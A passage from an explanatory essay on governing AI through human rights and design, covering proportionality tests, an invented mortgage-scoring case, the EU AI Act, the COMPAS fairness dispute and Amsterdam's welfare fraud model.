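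Even so, much of the field pays little attention to rights. According to the Chatham House paper, many sets of AI principles never mention them, and of those that do, only about 15 per cent use them as a framework. One reason is that developers who meet to discuss responsible AI seldom invite anyone who works on human rights.

### The steps of the test

Rights conflict with each other and with public interests. The settled method for handling these conflicts applies only to rights that states may limit. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no limits, but most of the rights that AI systems affect do. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict expression only if the restriction is set out in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of the purposes it lists, such as public safety or protecting the rights of others.

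Courts divide the test in slightly different ways, but a full version has seven questions. Suppose a city's police want to scan faces at a protest march.

1. Which right is at stake? Here it is the marchers' privacy and their freedom of assembly.
2. Is there an interference with it? There is if the cameras record who marched, or if the prospect of being recorded keeps people at home.
3. Does the measure have a legal basis? A published law must say when the police may do this. An internal memo is not enough.
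4. Does it have a legitimate aim? Preventing violence is one. Finding out who opposes the mayor is not.
5. Is it suitable? The cameras must actually help to prevent violence, which they cannot do if they fail to pick known attackers out of a moving crowd.
6. Is it necessary? If extra officers along the route would work as well and intrude less, the police must use them instead.
7. Is the balance fair? Even the mildest effective measure can cost too much, for instance if it frightens off thousands of peaceful marchers in order to catch one pickpocket.

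The last four questions make up the proportionality test. A measure that fails any question after the second is unlawful, so asking the questions in order saves work. For example, if the real aim was to identify the mayor's opponents, nobody needs to measure the cameras' accuracy.

### An invented loan case

The bank is a private company, so a refused applicant would normally rely on discrimination law, which combines much of this test in one rule. The European Union's racial equality directive of 2000 covers services such as loans. Under the directive, a practice that appears neutral is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Nobody has to intend the disadvantage. A private lender needs no statute to refuse a loan, so the question about legal basis mostly does not arise,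 though data protection law still requires a lawful ground for processing the applicants' data.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a mortgage, and that the scorer never sees anyone's ethnic origin. It approves 620 applicants from the first group and 430 from the second. The ratio of the approval rates is

0.43 / 0.62 ≈ 0.69

With this many applicants, chance does not plausibly explain the gap. European law sets no fixed figure for a "particular disadvantage", but American agencies use a rule of thumb in hiring cases that a ratio below 0.8 needs an explanation. The ratio here is 0.69, well below that threshold. Approval rates are only one of several competing measures of fairness, but they are the natural starting point for this test because they show who did not get a loan.

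Once applicants have shown facts that suggest discrimination, the directive puts the burden of proof on the bank. The bank's aim of avoiding loans to people who will not repay is legitimate. The bank can show that the scorer is suitable for that aim by comparing old scores with whether borrowers later repaid, because people with low scores defaulted more often.

Necessity is harder. Suppose that the assessor presses the bank to look for alternatives, and its engineers train a second model that approves 600 people from the first group and 520 from the second. The ratio rises to 0.52 / 0.60 ≈ 0.87. But the second model is a little worse at predicting who will repay. Of the 1,050 loans under the present scorer, 42 end in default. Of the 1,120 under the alternative, 56 do. If a repaid loan earns the bank €4,000 and a default costs it €30,000, its profits are:

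present scorer: 1,008 × €4,000 − 42 × €30,000 = €2,772,000

alternative: 1,064 × €4,000 − 56 × €30,000 = €2,576,000

The alternative would therefore cost the bank €196,000, or about 7 per cent of its profit on these loans.

| Step | Finding in the invented case | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Right at stake | Equal treatment regardless of ethnic origin | A lawyer |
| Disadvantage | Approval ratio of 0.69 | Anyone who has the decisions and knows each applicant's group |
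| Aim | Avoiding loans that borrowers will not repay | A lawyer who reads the bank's policy |
| Suitability | People with low scores default more often | A statistician with the scores and repayment records |
| Necessity | Another model reaches 0.87 | Someone who can build credit models |
| Balance | €196,000 against 90 more approvals in the second group | A judge who has all the findings above |

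Necessity is the step that the assessor cannot complete by treating the system as a black box. The assessor could study the scorer's refusals for years without learning that the second model was possible. Someone had to know, for instance, that a record of rent payments can stand in for a long credit history, and then train a model on the bank's data to see what happened. But nobody had to explain why the existing network refused a particular applicant. The missing knowledge was about other systems that the bank could build, and an engineer could acquire it without examining the existing network's internal workings.

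Because the burden of proof is on the bank, an outsider can insist that it search for alternatives, so she doesn't have to search herself. But the bank may try two models and give up, and only someone who has built models can tell whether that was a serious effort. Even a serious search can't prove that no better model exists.

Judges face the same difficulty in cases that don't involve AI. In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the electricity company had tried to stop tampering by hanging its meters six or seven metres up, where residents could not easily read them. Elsewhere the meters were at a normal height. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice left the final decision to the Bulgarian tribunal but told it to check whether other methods would have stopped the tampering, which required knowledge of electricity meters. The Court noted the claim that other companies had returned their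 meters to normal heights and protected them by different techniques.

On a strict reading of necessity, the bank has to switch only if the alternative model serves its aim equally well, and this one does not quite. The €196,000 is then weighed in the final balance. The bank can point out that under the alternative 20 fewer people in the first group get a loan and 14 more borrowers default, which harms them as well as the bank. Against this, 90 more people in the disadvantaged group can buy a home, and the bank still makes a good profit. The Court of Justice has held, in a case about job-sharing, that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely by showing that avoiding it would cost more. On these figures the present scorer looks hard to defend, though the answer would probably be different if the alternative wiped out most of the bank's profit.

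To calculate the ratio of 0.69, someone must first know each applicant's ethnic origin. Banks often do not record this information, and data protection law tightly restricts its use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends that permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to other kinds of AI, where it is strictly necessary.

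### How the AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act turns much of this way of thinking into general rules and sorts systems largely by their use. Article 5 bans certain practices, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law. The rest have uses that the Act lists in areas such as education, employment, policing and essential services, including scoring people's creditworthiness.

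Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A program sold for scoring mortgage applicants is high-risk, but much the same program generally would not be if it were sold for choosing who receives advertisements. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit-scoring category, even though it may examine the same customers.

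The treatment of face recognition shows how finely the Act divides uses of a single technique.

| Use of face recognition | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Building or expanding a face database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | Banned |
| Police identifying people remotely, in real time, in public places | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Police searching recorded footage afterwards | High-risk |
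| Checking that a traveller matches their own passport photograph | Neither banned nor high-risk |

The police may use real-time identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. Software that analyses faces can also fall under two related bans. One is on inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and the other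 is on sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce such things as their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

The ban on scraping is an exception to the general pattern. It concerns how someone assembled a database, which in Ratti's terms is a structural characteristic, and it applies even if the planned use of the database is harmless.

The newest bans depend even less on a system's purpose. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce sexual abuse material involving children, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher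 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

Users break this rule only if they set out to make such material. Providers break it if they sell a system intended for the purpose, or if they sell one without reasonable and adequate safeguards when such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. The European Union lists possible safeguards in the Omnibus, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output, and expects them to match the state of the art. An outsider can test whether an image generator will undress a person in a photograph, but judging whether its maker could reasonably have prevented this again requires knowing how such systems can be built.

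The preamble to the Omnibus also applies the proportionality test to the new bans. The European Union accepts that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It justifies this by citing their aim of protecting other people's dignity and privacy, and their narrow scope, which excludes cartoons, consenting adults and people who produce such images by accident. The reasoning is sensible, but the legislators were judging their own work. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, complains that the legislators rushed the bans through when the Act already had a proper procedure for adding to Article 5.

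Whether the Act covers a system depends on how the system works as well as on its purpose. The system must "infer" from its input how to generate its output. The bank's imaginary rival may therefore fall outside the Act if people wrote its table of points by hand. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights objects to narrow readings of the Act's definition of an AI system because simple systems can discriminate too. Discrimination law does not require inference, so it would treat the two lenders alike.

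Providers can also exempt a system on the high-risk list if they judge that it does only a narrow or preparatory task, though they must register this judgement. FRA found people working with the same system who disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The bank could not use this exemption because a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk under the Act.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties depend on a system's purpose and will require providers to manage risks, control the quality of their training data and document how the system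 works.

### Assessing the effect on rights before use

Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The bank is therefore covered. As FRA sets out, the assessment must describe:

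- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will do so
- the kinds of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise

The bank must send the results to a regulator and update them when any of these things changes. The courts decide whether the bank is violating anyone's rights, so the bank does not have to.

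The list does not require the bank to consider whether a less harmful system would do. The bank could describe its process, note that the scorer may refuse more applicants from one ethnic group, put a loan officer in charge of complaints and submit the form, all without training a second model for comparison. Data protection law partly fills the gap. It has its own impact assessment, which the bank may draw on and which must cover whether the use of personal data is necessary and proportionate. But a bank can show that it needs its customers' data without considering whether a different model would treat them better. An assessor who wants to apply the full test of necessity will have to add that question.

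Few organisations do even a basic assessment systematically. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviewees built, sold, used or studied AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the providers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance and business risk, and some also looked for bias.

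Most of the people FRA spoke to had a narrow idea of which rights were at stake. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. One organisation that used AI to search for information on asylum seekers' home countries treated respect for the right to asylum as an "unspoken premise". An employer had measured bias by gender and age but changed none of its procedures afterwards. When FRA asked about remedies, people relied heavily on human checks of the output, which do little good if the checker simply trusts the machine or shares its bias.

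The timing of the interviews and the makeup of the sample explain some of this. The interviews took place soon after the EU adopted the Act, when no official template existed and the duties were years away. The sample was small and included nobody from a bank. Several interviewees welcomed the law and asked for practical help, such as questionnaires and training. One adviser was already using a workable, small-scale form of external assessment. The adviser asked what a system does and in what context, ruled out the irrelevant rights from a list of 50, and worked through the rest.

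Timing is a separate problem. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) observes that rights usually enter the discussion only after a system is in use, when harm has appeared and the courts are involved. Article 27 should bring rights in earlier, but it leaves the organisation to assess itself. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Under the Act, equality bodies and similar authorities can access the documents it requires and, in some situations, request technical tests. EDRi contends that the Omnibus has weakened or complicated these powers. If so, it is harder for these outside bodies to check whether the bank had looked for a better model.

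### The Council of Europe's treaty and method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty requires states to make sure activities throughout an AI system's life respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce the risks. It lists no banned products or high-risk uses and leaves most of the detail to each state.

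The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, and its ratification does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council.

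The treaty has an accompanying method for carrying out the assessments, called HUDERIA, short for the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. The Council's committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024, and its use is voluntary. It has four parts. Assessors first study the system's context, including how developers designed and built it and where it will be used, and consider whether AI is an appropriate solution at all. They then consult the people the system may affect. Next they rate each possible harm by how grave, widespread, reversible and likely it is. Finally they plan how to reduce the harms.

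In principle, this is a better instrument than Article 27. Asking whether AI is appropriate would lead assessors of the bank's scorer to consider alternatives that the Article 27 list omits, and refused applicants might tell them about harms that nobody at the bank had considered. However, it requires more knowledge of how the system was built than an external assessor is likely to have. It is also not binding on anyone, while Article 27 will bind the bank from December 2027.

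### Objections to rights as the standard

Human rights law developed to restrain governments, but most AI comes from companies. The usual argument for holding companies to human rights standards rests on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. According to the Chatham House paper, the principles make every company responsible for respecting human rights wherever it operates and for investigating its own effects on them, though people have only a patchy understanding of how far companies' responsibilities extend. The principles do not by themselves give an applicant the right to sue a bank that refused them.

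The new treaty has not settled the matter, because it lets each party choose how to deal with private firms. The Dutch Treaty Database records three different choices: Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to firms directly, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". In the loan case, an ordinary discrimination statute bound the bank. The objection is much weaker in countries that have such statutes. Without one, an assessor who cites human rights against a company is making a moral argument in legal terms.

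Another complaint is that rights belong to individuals, while AI can also harm whole societies. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* names societal interests alongside individual ones among the things AI can damage. Some versions of the complaint go too far, because rights can also cover collective harms. Indirect discrimination is a comparison between groups, so nobody could detect it by studying one applicant. Yeung and colleagues give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a firm involved in using data harvested unlawfully from millions of Facebook profiles to target voters. They treat this as an interference with the right to free and fair elections, which people can enjoy only together.

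Still, some harms spread so thinly that no one has a claim worth bringing. If recommendation software made everyone slightly worse informed, public debate could suffer badly without a single clear victim. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that the language of rights may leave out some collective goods and questions about the fair distribution of wealth, and that things other than human beings matter. They argue that respect for rights is necessary for acceptable AI but not sufficient. This is the right reply, but it means that an assessor who finds no breach of rights has shown only that a system meets one important requirement, not that it is acceptable.

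Some critics see human rights as Western values presented as universal, or even as a form of imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues grant that Western states have sometimes used human rights selectively and for political ends. But the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of 1948 included members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union, and anti-colonial movements later invoked human rights against Western powers. This history weakens the criticism but does not fully answer it, because people who agree on a right to privacy may still disagree about how much privacy it protects.

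That problem arises within a single country too. The last step of the test is to strike a fair balance, and reasonable people do this differently. According to the Chatham House paper, many campaigners hold that all face recognition violates human rights law. Jones, appealing to the same rights, replies there that the law permits it if it is properly designed and limited and there are good safety or security reasons for it.

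The standard defence is that judges rely on earlier rulings when they balance. Yeung and colleagues point to a large body of rulings that show which interferences courts have accepted and why. Courts can extend it to new technology, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it devised tests for the bulk interception of online messages. This answers the charge that rights are mere slogans, but it does less to make results predictable in areas with few rulings. Judges have no precedent for deciding whether €196,000 is too much to ask of the imaginary bank, and two careful judges could disagree about it. They would know what they disagreed about, because both would have accepted the ratio of 0.69, the bank's aim and the existence of the second model.

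## The view that commitments must be built into the system

In the invented loan case, the assessor found the gap between the two ethnic groups, but 90 more families had a chance of a mortgage only because an engineer had trained a second model. People who do ethics in AI start from cases like this. They see ethical problems as "failures of design", in Ratti's phrase. They hold that a system usually treats people badly because of the data, target and measures of success its builders chose, and that the remedy is to choose better ones.

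If this view is right, an outside verdict achieves little until it changes a design, and often it changes nothing. Chatham House points to gaps in the processes for ensuring that organisations reform their algorithms after an audit. Verdicts also tend to come late. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts observes in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. The bank may have turned away hundreds of families by the time anyone compares its approval rates.

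Some commitments also can't be honoured until someone invents a way to do it. A hospital may want to publish useful statistics without exposing any patient, and a court can order it to do so, but neither can supply the method. Computer scientists have developed two. Under *k*-anonymity, the hospital makes details such as age and postcode less precise until every patient in a table shares them with at least *k* − 1 others. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one patient's record can affect the published results, usually by adding random noise. Computer scientists who invent such methods help honour an existing commitment and also change how much privacy a society can reasonably demand.

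### Are outside principles too vague to use?

Builders commonly complain that ethics from outside gives them nothing to build, even though many principles have been published. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them published after 2016, and sorted their contents under eleven headings. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

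| Principle | Documents that mention it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, though the first five appear in more than half. Documents that name the same principle can also mean different things by it. "Justice and fairness" covers demands ranging from unbiased data to a right of redress. Documents that ask for transparency differ over what an organisation should disclose, such as its source code, its use of data, the system's limitations or the person responsible for it. They also differ over how to achieve transparency. Jobin and colleagues found that audits were proposed mainly by data protection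 offices and non-profit organisations, and technical solutions mostly by the private sector.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that words like "fairness" and "dignity" name essentially contested concepts, which reasonable people sincerely interpret in conflicting ways that lead to different requirements. People can therefore agree on a word and discover that they disagree about what it requires only when someone has to write the software. Supporting a principle also doesn't mean supporting the rules that people derive from it. Everyone at a bank may accept that lending should be fair without accepting equal approval rates, which need a justification of their own.

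Other critics focus on practical problems. Ratti cites Morley and colleagues' *From What to How* (2020) for the complaint that people who build AI lack guidance and methods for applying ethics in their daily work. The harshest criticism comes from Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), which calls the principles meaningless, because they are contested or incoherent; isolated, because the surrounding industry and education system largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences.

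Ratti replies that people weigh principles instead of following them like rules, and that communities turn the results into standards, as happened in medicine after the Belmont Report. Mittelstadt's own account of medicine shows how this works. The Belmont Report responded to abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study and other research on human subjects. Today doctors seldom appeal to its principles, or to any others, when they decide how to treat a patient, because hospital policies, ethics committees, licensing boards and earlier cases have already translated the principles into practice. A researcher testing a drug does not have to work out what respect for persons means, because a committee will tell her what the consent form must contain.

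Defenders of AI guidelines add that the guidelines are young and that the faults Munn lists can be fixed and are starting to be fixed in some guidelines. Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) concedes that principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argues that their main value is their influence on the culture of AI developers.

These replies refute the charge that principles are meaningless. A constitutional guarantee of equal treatment settles few cases by itself, but it defines what courts argue about. The charge that principles are isolated is harder to dismiss, because the Belmont example also supports it. Mittelstadt lists four things that medicine has and AI development lacks: a common aim (the patient's health), a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.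 Ratti accepts this criticism of the comparison between the two professions and bases the principles on common morality instead, which may protect their authority. But Ratti's answer to Munn still requires a community that can translate principles into practice, and Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks one.

Critics are right that voluntary codes do little by themselves. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A wider review of research on such codes found that having one made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation made it part of its culture and enforced it.

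In 2019 Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties to put the interests of users and data subjects first. The EU's AI Act has since introduced heavy fines but no general duty of that kind, and its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Binding law has therefore weakened Munn's third charge, at least in Europe, but has not fully answered it.

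### From a right to a design requirement

One way to close the gap is to make the translation part of the design process. Thompson (2020), in *Research summary*, describes how Evgeni Aizenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven propose to do this in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*. They take the values of human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They then use what they call a values hierarchy to translate each value into norms, which state what the value means in a given setting, and the norms into requirements that an engineer can implement.

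In their example, the people affected by a system might interpret privacy as three norms: they can give informed consent to the use of their data, the data stay confidential, and they can have the data erased. Each norm leads to at least one requirement. For the mortgage scorer, these might be a consent screen that an applicant can decline, encryption of the files, and a command that deletes a file on request. Deleting an applicant's file from the training sample does not remove its effect on the trained model, so the bank must decide whether "erased" means deleting the record or also retraining the model.

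Aizenberg and van den Hoven fill in the hierarchy by repeating three kinds of investigation. In conceptual work, the team identifies whom the system affects and which values are at stake. In empirical work, it finds out what those people need and think. In technical work, it builds and tests solutions. The method borrows from participatory design, in which the people affected help to design the system rather than merely comment on it. They may also conclude that nobody should build it. Thompson gives the example of care robots, since many people who would receive such care would prefer a human being.

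This answers much of the complaint about vagueness, but it leaves open who counts as affected, when the team may stop, and whether an outside body should certify the process. Mittelstadt has a more basic doubt about all these methods. They bring values and people into the process, but they do not let anyone put a value into a product, and they cannot easily show how far the finished product reflects one. A team could consult every group of borrowers and still build a scorer that discriminates. The external assessor would still have to compare the finished scorer with the commitment.

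### Value alignment

A values hierarchy suits a system with one task. For systems that do many things, researchers speak of value alignment, the problem of making them act in line with human values. Ratti treats this as a central part of ethics in AI and calls Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) a classic on the subject. Gabriel distinguishes the technical question of how to encode values in a system from the normative question of which values to encode.

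The normative question arises even for simple instructions. Suppose the bank tells an AI agent to reduce defaults. An agent that followed the words literally could refuse every applicant. One that followed the bank's intention would lend to people who are likely to repay, and might discriminate. One that followed moral values would also avoid discrimination, but only by somebody's definition of it. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true moral theory, and that shared support for human rights is one place to start.

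An essay in the Catalan journal Revista IDEES describes two ways designers might build values into a machine. In the top-down approach, they choose an ethical theory and program it in, so they must first find one that is not controversial. In the bottom-up approach, the system learns from examples of what people consider right, but what most people consider right may still be wrong. The essay raises this objection to the Moral Machine experiment, in which MIT researchers asked the public whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

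Developers of language models have since combined the two routes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) added a list of written principles. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own drafts, and they then guide the comparisons used in further training. The list that Anthropic published in 2023 drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Few, if any, known methods connect an outside commitment to a learned model more directly. But one of the principles asks for the answer that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood, and those words are as imprecise in a training procedure as in a company's code. Training still determines what they mean in each case, without anyone having to write down a decision.

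### What the COMPAS dispute left open

The dispute over the COMPAS risk tool shows that counting violations of fairness does not settle whether a system is fair, though being able to count them makes fairness look easier to build in than brotherhood.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used records from Broward County, Florida. The journalists took 7,214 defendants with COMPAS scores, treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending, and checked who was arrested again within two years.

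| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS flagged | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share of those who did reoffend whom COMPAS failed to flag | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: share of those whom COMPAS flagged who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a higher-risk label, while White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have a lower-risk label. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, which now trades as Equivant, relied on the third row, which shows that the label meant much the same for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still maintains that the journalists reached a false conclusion because their statistics ignored the groups'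 different rates of reoffending.

Ratti calls Northpointe's measure calibration, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) distinguishes calibration from predictive parity. Calibration requires that, at each score, the same proportion of people reoffend in both groups, while predictive parity requires this only for the people above a chosen cut-off, taken together. Northpointe appealed to predictive parity and other critics of ProPublica appealed to calibration, and COMPAS roughly satisfies both.

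Chouldechova then shows why the rows of the table conflict. Four quantities are involved, each of them for a single group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

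Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags a share (1 − *FNR*) of them. The number of true positives is therefore

*TP* = *pN*(1 − *FNR*)

True positives make up a share *PPV* of everyone whom the tool flags, so it flags *TP*/*PPV* people in all. The rest of these are false positives:

*FP* = *TP*/*PPV* − *TP* = *TP* × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*

Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

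*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

Now suppose that a tool has a *PPV* of 0.6 and an *FNR* of 0.3 in two groups, and that half of the first group reoffend but only three in ten of the second. The false positive rates are:

first group: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 46.7%

second group: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 20%

Someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label if they belong to the first group, even though labelled people reoffend at the same rate in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. When base rates differ, builders can't equalise all three measures for a tool that flags some people correctly and others wrongly.

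The builders can choose which measure will differ between the groups. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 20 per cent while keeping the *PPV* at 0.6 would mean missing 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. If the builders could improve the tool enough to reach that false positive rate while still missing only 30 per cent, the label would mean a 78 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. A judge who read it the same way for everyone would then be too harsh on the second group. The algebra doesn't determine which outcome is better, so the choice depends on who should bear the harm from mistakes.

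The answer also depends on what the court does with the label. If it leads to a longer sentence, a false positive harms the defendant. Chouldechova notes that American federal courts use another risk tool to direct efforts to reduce reoffending. There, a high score may lead to help, and a false negative could be the worse error. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the goals differ, and they are not part of the software. Chouldechova concludes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise holds that practitioners must choose among ethical trade-offs according to the setting.

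The numbers that go into the formula also depend on how people have been treated. ProPublica counted new arrests, not new crimes. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, people there face more arrests for the same conduct, and *p* partly measures policing. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) reports the view of the philosophers Lazar and Stone that the moral weight of a gap in error rates depends on how much background injustice the worse-off group already suffers. A table of correct and incorrect predictions does not record that injustice.

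The competing measures also differ in how sensitive they are to mistakes in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had assembled its main data set. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the predictive values, but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. The error therefore barely weakens ProPublica's charge and leaves the moral dispute unchanged.

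### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare officials knew about disputes like this one and tried to build fairness in from the start. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its design in 2019. Investigators of welfare applications can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out the applications that deserved investigation, so that it could investigate fewer people and choose them better.

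The city chose a type of model that is fairly easy to inspect. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier claims for benefits. The builders left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and consulted experts, the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte.

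They also had to pick a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
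| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants come off worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That choice is defensible, but ProPublica used the third measure. The difference matters to individuals because, on these figures, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch ones did not warrant investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure on its own measure to match the Dutch figure of 13.7 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one.

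In a trial on past applications, the first model was almost twice as likely to flag someone wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality. The builders responded by reweighting the training data. Among applicants whom earlier investigators had judged worth investigating, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more. Among the rest they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap on the fourth measure had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the builders had not tried to correct.

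From June to August 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to flag women wrongly than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias as convincingly. In November 2023 the city official responsible stopped the pilot, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

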